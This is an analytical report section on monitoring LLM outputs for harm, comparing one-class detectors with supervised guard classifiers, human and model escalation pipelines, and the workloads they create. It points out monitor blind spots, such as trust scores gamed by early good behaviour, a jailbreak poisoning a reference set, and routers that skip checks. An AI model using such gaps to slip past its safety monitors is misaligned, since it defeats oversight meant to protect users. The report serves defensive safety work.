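Both detectors send the company's reviewers about 51,000 outputs a day, more than 98% of them harmless. At one minute each, the reviews would take 850 hours a day, or 106 eight-hour shifts. But the one-class detector leaves more than five times as many unsafe outputs unreviewed as the supervised classifier does.

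When harm is this rare, safe text makes up nearly the whole review queue, so the review rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. Recall at 5% FPR is therefore roughly the share of harmful outputs that reviewers will see if they can read 5% of traffic. For a company with a fixed number of reviewers, this makes it a better guide than AUROC or selective risk.

The company could try to make up for the lower recall by also reviewing a random sample of released outputs. To cut the one-class detector's misses from 281 to 52, reviewers would have to read about 81% of the outputs it released, or about 774,000 more a day. Even with a one-class detector, both options cost much less than the 1,000,000 it would cost to have no detector and no reviewers.

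An operator can instead fix recall at 95% and accept however many reviews that takes. The FPR@95 figures in *Trust The Typical* should show how many, but they seem to use the reverse definition of the measure, so they can be read in two ways. The next table gives the results of both readings for the same million texts. The benchmarks consist of prompts, so the comparison applies to an input detector.

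| Detector | Benchmark | Published FPR@95 | Usual definition: daily reviews at 95% recall | Reverse definition: daily misses at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 with one-class SVM | OffensEval | 2.0% | 21,000 | 20 |
| T3 with Gaussian mixture | OffensEval | 2.5% | 26,000 | 25 |
| PolyGuard (supervised) | OffensEval | 53.2% | 532,000 | 532 |
| T3 with Gaussian mixture | BeaverTails | 78.5% | 785,000 | 785 |
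| PolyGuard (supervised) | BeaverTails | 72.7% | 727,000 | 727 |

The rows differ in workload under the usual definition, which fixes misses at 50, and in misses under the reverse definition, which fixes reviews at about 50,000. Under both, T3's results depend heavily on the kind of harm. On offensive tweets, reviewers could handle its alarms and would see nearly all of the harm. On the ordinary-sounding questions in BeaverTails, they would have to read more than three quarters of all traffic or miss more than three quarters of the harm. PolyGuard does little better on those questions.

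T3's OffensEval rows are also too optimistic for most companies, because that test contains no harmless tweets. A company whose traffic includes harmless content could have a much longer review queue.

Automatic blocking would shorten the queue, but at these costs it requires a very low false positive rate. To block half of the 1,000 unsafe outputs with 90% precision, a detector could wrongly block at most 55 of the 999,000 safe ones, a false positive rate below 0.006%. At that rate, a test set with 10,000 safe texts would be expected to produce fewer than one false positive, too few to verify the rate.

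### What reviewers get to see

No published study appears to measure how often one-class detectors and supervised classifiers abstain on the same LLM outputs. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) compares several abstention rules, from fixed to adaptive thresholds, but not the two kinds of detector. The closest equivalent comes from auditing, where accountants also have time to check only a small part of what a detector scores.

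Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, compared nine detectors fitted without labels, a supervised classifier, and a detector that learns from auditors' feedback. They tested all three approaches on four companies' real ledgers, with artificial anomalies added, and on a public synthetic ledger. They ranked entries by score and looked at those an auditor would reach within a fixed review budget.

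On the largest company ledger, with about 280,000 entries, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies in their first 100 entries. At least 95.8 of those 98 were of a single kind, entries posted to an account that the company had never used, so an auditor who worked through the list would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds.

Gronewald and colleagues propose a measure that limits the credit for any one kind of anomaly. With a budget of 100 and five kinds, a detector gets credit for at most 20 finds of each kind. A list with 96 anomalies of one kind and two of another then scores (20/20 + 2/20)/5 = 0.22 out of 1. A nearest-neighbour detector found a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds, and it scored at least 0.284.

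Training with labels did not guarantee finding every kind of anomaly either. The public ledger has eight kinds, and the supervised classifier missed one of them in its first 1,000 entries. The best nearest-neighbour detector first reached that kind at position 4,641. Two simpler detectors, which examine each field of an entry separately, had lower precision but found all eight kinds within 1,386 entries.

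Average recall can hide the same problem in text. In MOOD, the Gemma 2 9B guard caught 83% of responses that steer users into harm and none of the insecure code. Reviewers who saw only its flagged cases would not know that it was missing insecure code. A comparison at a fixed review rate should therefore report recall for each kind of harm.

Feeding the reviewers' verdicts back into the detector may not fix this. When Gronewald and colleagues did so on the public ledger, the anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the number of different kinds rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The new labels came from the top of the detector's own ranking, so they mostly added information about anomalies it could already find. Random checks of released text avoid this bias, but they are slow. In the example with a million outputs, LEARNEDMASK-LORA releases 281 unsafe ones among some 949,000, so a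 reviewer would read about 3,400 released outputs for each unsafe one found.

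## Escalation in experiments and in deployed systems

An operator who sends doubtful cases to review needs a way to pick them out and a reviewer who decides them better than the detector does. In most published experiments, the reviewer is a larger model. Experiments designed for human review use the dataset's labels in place of reviewers' verdicts, and nobody reads the escalated cases. Most of these systems escalate a text because the detector's verdict is uncertain, and hardly any because the text is unlike the training data.

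### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied when a person should check an LLM that moderates online content. They tested short texts and videos, so their results concern content moderation in general, not chatbot answers specifically. The LLM judges each item by writing one digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy does not settle the case. A small linear model then estimates the probability that this verdict is right. It uses the probabilities of the possible digits, the LLM's reported confidence, and whether the LLM answered 2 or 3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the item goes to a person.

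These signals measure ambiguity, so an item unlike anything in the training data reaches a person only if the LLM's uncertainty about it happens to be high. The predictor also needs labelled examples of right and wrong verdicts, about 3,500 for the texts and 800 for the videos.

With GPT-4o-mini moderating texts, the predictor separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.84 for the LLM's highest token probability. It escalated 148 of about 900 verdicts, while a rule based on that token probability escalated 339. Results on the videos were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor's AUROC was 0.68, below the 0.75 of the simple rules. It escalated only 20 verdicts, so at least 25 of the LLM's 45 mistakes in the test never reached a reviewer.

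The paper also reports large savings. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the cost falls from $127 when the operator trusts every verdict to $38 with the predictor. But the cost formula credits each caught mistake twice:

cost = c_mis·FP + (c_rev − c_mis)·TN + c_rev·FN

Here c_mis is the cost of an undetected mistake and c_rev is the cost of a review. FP counts the mistakes the system accepts without review, TN the mistakes it sends to review, and FN the correct verdicts it sends to review. Sending a mistake to review removes it from the first term, which already saves c_mis, but the second term subtracts c_mis again.

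In these experiments a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a mistake, so review lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. On the texts, the 148 reviews cost as much as 95 mistakes. The published F1 scores imply that they catch about 105 of the 150 mistakes, or 70%, but this lowers the total cost by only about 7%. On the videos, the predictor escalates 80 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Reviewing them costs as much as 51 mistakes, but the test contains only 45, so trusting every verdict would have had a lower total cost.

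The predictor still beats the simpler rules on the texts, because the rules escalate more than twice as many verdicts to catch a similar number of mistakes. A safety team would normally weigh a missed harm much more heavily than a review, which makes escalation more worthwhile than it was here.

A system without a predictor can escalate whenever the moderator's own confidence is low. Hu measured how many errors this removes from the automatic verdicts of LLMs and guard models, again without human reviewers. When the six general-purpose LLMs rated their confidence from 1 to 10, the ratings matched accuracy better than the models' token probabilities did. But for all six, the token probabilities were better at ranking errors above correct verdicts, and that ranking determines which cases go to review.

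A low overall calibration error can also hide poor calibration on harmful text. OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items, has a calibration error of 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones, so its confidence is less reliable on the items where reviewers most need it. Small changes to the instructions can also change which kind of error is more common. This happened in 4 of 12 tests when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

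Specialised guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose LLMs and were better calibrated on average. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

### Passing cases to another model

Human review is not always possible, because some customers do not let anyone read their traffic. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, a paper from Microsoft, point out that major AI platforms offer settings with no data retention or with restricted human review. They propose a separate model that reads a text x and the guard's verdict ŷ, and estimates

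P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

where y is the true label. They train it on 12 public datasets of harmful, adversarial and harmless inputs, test it on a thirteenth, and repeat this until each dataset has served as the test.

In the most accurate version, GPT-5.4 receives ten labelled examples and judges whether the guard's verdict is right. It was correct 84% of the time for Granite Guardian, a guard model that was itself right 58% of the time. For two stronger guards, with accuracies of 68% and 69%, it was correct 79% and 83% of the time. Because there are only two labels, rejecting a verdict amounts to choosing the other label, so these gains show how much better GPT-5.4 classifies the texts than the guards do. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every text could use its verdicts instead of the guard's.

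GPT-5.4 returned no probabilities, so the tests of abstention use smaller models. If the operator accepts errors in 10% of automatic decisions, the guards can keep only 24% to 36% of their decisions, even with the best estimator for each guard, and the rest would need another reviewer. Faulkner and colleagues suggest a stronger automated evaluator where privacy rules allow one, but did not test this.

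The estimated probabilities are also unreliable on unfamiliar data, with a calibration error of at least 0.206. The paper therefore advises operators to choose thresholds from observed error rates. This is difficult because measuring those rates requires labels, and in the setting the paper addresses, nobody is allowed to read the texts. The guards can keep even fewer decisions when the text is also hidden from the evaluating model. If the model receives only a noisy string of bits derived from the text, two of the three guards can keep less than 2% of their decisions at a 10% error rate.

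Majhi and colleagues combined their low-compute classifiers into a pipeline called GuardChain and tested the whole hand-over, though only for prompts. GuardChain first checks prompts against fixed text patterns. LightGBM, a set of decision trees that uses word frequencies, then scores the remaining prompts, and those with scores within 0.15 of 0.5 go to Mamba-130M, a small language model. When the attacks come from familiar sources, only 1.9% of prompts reach Mamba, and the pipeline has an F1 of 0.91, against 0.97 for LightGBM alone. Nearly all of the drop appears when the fixed patterns are added.

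On attacks from unseen sources, escalating 20.3% of prompts to Mamba raises F1 from 0.44 to 0.57. Mamba alone scores 0.98, because it also classifies the attacks that LightGBM confidently passes. But flagging every prompt would score 0.985, because 97% of the test prompts are attacks. The published accuracy and recall imply that Mamba flags about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

Majhi and colleagues estimate that GuardChain costs $3.58 per million requests on this traffic, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone. However, the pipeline takes 43 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 24 for Mamba alone, because LightGBM is cheap to run but slow.

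*Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* uses "abstain" to mean that the system withholds the LLM's answer, and no person reviews the case afterwards. Escalation happens inside the system, where a query that can't be decided at one of four levels of checks moves on to a slower one. The detectors at the third level look for unsafe content, low confidence, questions beyond the model's knowledge, a tone unsuited to the subject, and repetition. The check for questions beyond the model's knowledge comes closest to novelty rejection, but it relies on cues such as recent dates and does not measure how unusual the text is.

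The paper calculates an average delay of 4.3 milliseconds from the share of queries that stop at each level, but the delay it measured is 42.8 milliseconds. In strict mode the system catches every unsafe prompt, but half of the prompts it blocks are safe. If half of the 600 test prompts were unsafe, a system that blocked everything would get the same result. The system is also more lenient with users who have built up a record of trust, which an attacker could exploit by behaving well at first.

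*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) applies escalation to the actions of AI agents, such as shell commands and database queries. Fixed rules handle the actions they match, and an LLM judge decides the rest. The system turns some of the judge's verdicts into new rules, which reduced the share of actions sent to the judge from 50% to 44% in replayed streams.

The system also gives the judge earlier verdicts as examples. Accuracy on the harder cases rose by only 2 percentage points when the system stored every verdict, but by 13 points when it stored only those on which two judges agreed. An operator who trains a detector on the outcomes of escalated cases should therefore check those outcomes first.

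The table compares the six systems.

| Study | What the system scores | Reason for escalation | Who decides next | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachar and colleagues | Online texts and videos | The LLM's verdict is probably wrong | People, represented by labels | 16–26% of texts, 5–27% of videos |
| Hu | Prompts, statements and prompt-response pairs | Low confidence | People, represented by labels | 50% in the main comparison |
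| Faulkner and colleagues | Inputs and the guard's verdict | The guard's verdict is probably wrong | A stronger model, proposed only | 64–76% at a 10% error rate |
| Majhi and colleagues | Prompts | Score near the boundary | A larger model | 1.9% with familiar attacks, 20.3% with unseen sources |
| *Improving LLM Reliability* | Prompts and draft answers | A check cannot decide | Slower detectors, then refusal | About 30% pass the first level |
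| Yang | Agents' actions | No rule decides | An LLM judge | 50%, falling to 44% |

The shares of cases escalated in experiments are not forecasts for live traffic. Bachar and colleagues designed their experiment so that about one verdict in six is wrong. A company that escalated 16% of a million outputs a day would need 160,000 reviews daily, or 333 eight-hour shifts at one minute per review.

### Staged monitoring on live traffic

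Developers publish much less about deployed systems, but Anthropic has reported some results. Constitutional Classifiers++, described by Cunningham and colleagues, checks every exchange with classifiers that need little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and says the system uses 40 times less compute than its baseline exchange classifier. Both stages use supervised classifiers, so a model rather than a person reviews the suspicious exchanges.

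This design differs from escalating whatever lies near the boundary. The cheap stage never blocks anything, so even an exchange that looks certainly harmful gets a second check. Let r₁ and f₁ be the shares of unsafe and safe exchanges that the cheap stage passes on, and let r₂ and f₂ be the shares of those that the expensive stage blocks. Then

recall = r₁·r₂

FPR = f₁·f₂

average computing cost = c₁ + e·c₂

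where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that reaches the expensive one.

Suppose the first stage sends 95% of unsafe exchanges and 5% of safe ones to a second stage, which blocks 95% of the unsafe exchanges and 1% of the safe ones it receives. Recall is then about 90% and the false positive rate is 0.05%. If the second stage costs 100 times as much to run as the first and unsafe exchanges are rare, the average cost per exchange is about 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 times the cost of the first stage, compared with 100 times for running the second stage on everything.

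These figures are invented. A false positive rate of 1% is harder to reach in the later stage than on ordinary traffic, because the safe exchanges that get there already look suspicious. The first stage also limits the recall of the whole system, because the exchanges it lets through never reach a later stage.

At a million exchanges a day, a 0.05% refusal rate means 500 refusals a day. Even if all of them were mistakes, that would be a hundredth of the false alarms at the 5% false positive rate common in research papers. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how much harmful content gets through.

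#### One-class detectors outside the laboratory

T3 comes closest to deployment in a test inside vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. *Trust The Typical* reports checking responses every 20 tokens on an Nvidia H200 GPU, in batches of 32 requests. T3 ran alongside text generation in a process that is otherwise mostly idle. Generation took 1.5% longer with 500 prompts and 6% longer with 5,000.

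This laboratory test measured only speed, not how accurately T3 judges unfinished answers. The safe reference set in the paper's main tests is mostly instructions to a chatbot. Even when an answer is harmless, its first 20 tokens differ in form from an instruction, so an operator would probably need a reference set of partial answers and a new measurement of false alarms. The overhead may also depend on the size of the workload, since it quadrupled when the number of prompts grew tenfold.

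No developer appears to have publicly documented a detector fitted only to safe text that decides what users see in production. The nearest example is Sangfor's search for clusters of unusual texts, but it compares traffic with training data that include harmful texts. The search also only sends clusters to staff, while a supervised guard does the blocking, so a false alarm takes up some staff time but doesn't block a customer's answer.

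Flagging groups of similar texts for review is easier than blocking, because staff can examine one group of 30 texts instead of 30 separate alarms, and they can do it hours later. Companies may be running detectors trained only on safe text without saying so, since they have reasons to keep their defences secret. But there are no public examples, so the published evidence about false alarms from such detectors comes from benchmarks.

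### How reliable reviewers are

Bachar and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that a review always corrects a mistake, and Hu leaves reviewed items out of the error rates. In practice, reviewers disagree, and they disagree most about the kind of ambiguous case that a detector escalates. Reviewers are therefore probably less accurate on escalated texts than on randomly chosen ones.

Direct measurements are scarce. Yang had a second annotator relabel the test actions independently, and the two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If there were two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.82 would mean that the annotators agreed on 91% of cases, which is high, but the labels for the other 9% would depend on who assigned them.

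In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs from different companies label 32,460 samples, including prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions. The LLMs fully agreed on 20,133 samples. People decided the remaining 12,327 (38%), where the LLMs disagreed.

Disagreement about safety alone was probably lower, because the LLMs also had to agree on which of 15 categories of harm applied, and more than a third of the unsafe samples fall into several categories. The samples also come from safety benchmarks, where difficult cases are far more common than in ordinary traffic. Still, requiring several models to agree leaves people with a lot to read. The human decisions became the benchmark's correct labels, so the benchmark can't measure how often the people were wrong.

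Human safety labels are not always reliable, as Tehabsim and colleagues found in HarmBench and StrongREJECT. A written policy with examples may reduce such problems. The digit 3 in Bachar and colleagues' scheme helps find gaps in the policy. If reviewers disagree because the policy is unclear, adding reviewers won't settle the cases.

Reviewers' small error rates matter a great deal when most of the queue is harmless. In the earlier example with a million outputs, the linear probe sends reviewers 948 unsafe outputs and 49,950 safe ones. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly block 2% of the safe ones. They then block 853 unsafe outputs and 999 safe ones, so more than half of what they block is harmless. A second reviewer could check the 1,852 blocked outputs with little extra work, but this would not catch the 95 unsafe outputs that the first reviewer released.

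### What each approach needs in operation

The table sets out the continuing work that each kind of detector creates once it is running.

| Need | Supervised classifier | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe labels | Examples of each important kind of harm, renewed as harm changes | None for fitting, but some to measure recall |
| Safe text | Harmless examples, including ones that resemble harm | A reference set that covers the languages, topics and products in live traffic |
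| Updates | Retraining, with checks on older kinds of harm | New safe text and a new threshold when traffic changes |
| Review | Uncertain or suspicious cases | Unusual cases, whose number can jump when harmless traffic changes |
| Main blind spot | Harm that the classifier confidently passes | Harm that resembles ordinary text |

#### Labels and retraining

Sangfor's update process takes little staff time, but it retrains the whole guard for each new threat.

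RouteGuard, the system that Mo and colleagues propose, avoids full retraining by using several small guards, each for one area of harm. A router classifies each conversation and sends it to the relevant guards, or to none if it seems safe. To cover a new area, the developer trains one new guard, leaves the others unchanged and adjusts the router on 20% of the combined data. The main benefit is easier maintenance. RouteGuard distinguished safe from unsafe samples about as well as the best single guard on familiar datasets, with an F1 of 91.5 against 91.4. The router also adds a new way to miss harm, because no guard checks a conversation that the router classifies as safe.

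#### A clean and current reference set

Live traffic is the obvious source for an up-to-date reference set, but some of it is unsafe. If 0.1% is unsafe, a random sample of 40,000 texts contains about 40 unsafe ones.

Forty texts hardly change an average, but they can matter to a method that relies on nearby texts. T3's precision feature needs only one nearby reference text, so a single jailbreak in the reference set can make later copies of it look typical. Filtering the sample with a supervised guard would remove much of the known harmful content, although the detector would then depend indirectly on unsafe labels. Reviewing all 40,000 texts by hand would take 83 eight-hour shifts at a minute per text, and each update would require some further reading.

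#### Review capacity

The operator has to plan for average days and for days when harmless changes in model outputs fill a one-class detector's review queue. Without spare reviewers, the operator has to let cases wait or raise the threshold and miss more harmful outputs. A fixed daily quota of the highest-scoring cases keeps the workload stable, but when the queue is full of harmless new outputs, they can push harmful ones out of the quota.

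A supervised classifier's review queue can grow in the same way, though it usually grew less in the tests on new harmless text. If customers forbid human access to their data, only an automated second stage can handle doubtful cases.

#### Delay

The automated second stages in these studies add tens of milliseconds, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. A human reviewer needs at least several seconds to read an answer and may not get to it for hours. Human review before release therefore suits e-mails, uploaded videos and an agent's irreversible actions better than live chat.

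While a doubtful answer waits for review, a chatbot operator must either withhold it or release it. If the operator withholds it, every harmless answer in the queue looks like a refusal to the user. If the operator releases it, the review can no longer prevent any harm the answer causes, though it can still lead to action against an abusive account and provide a label for the next version of the detector.
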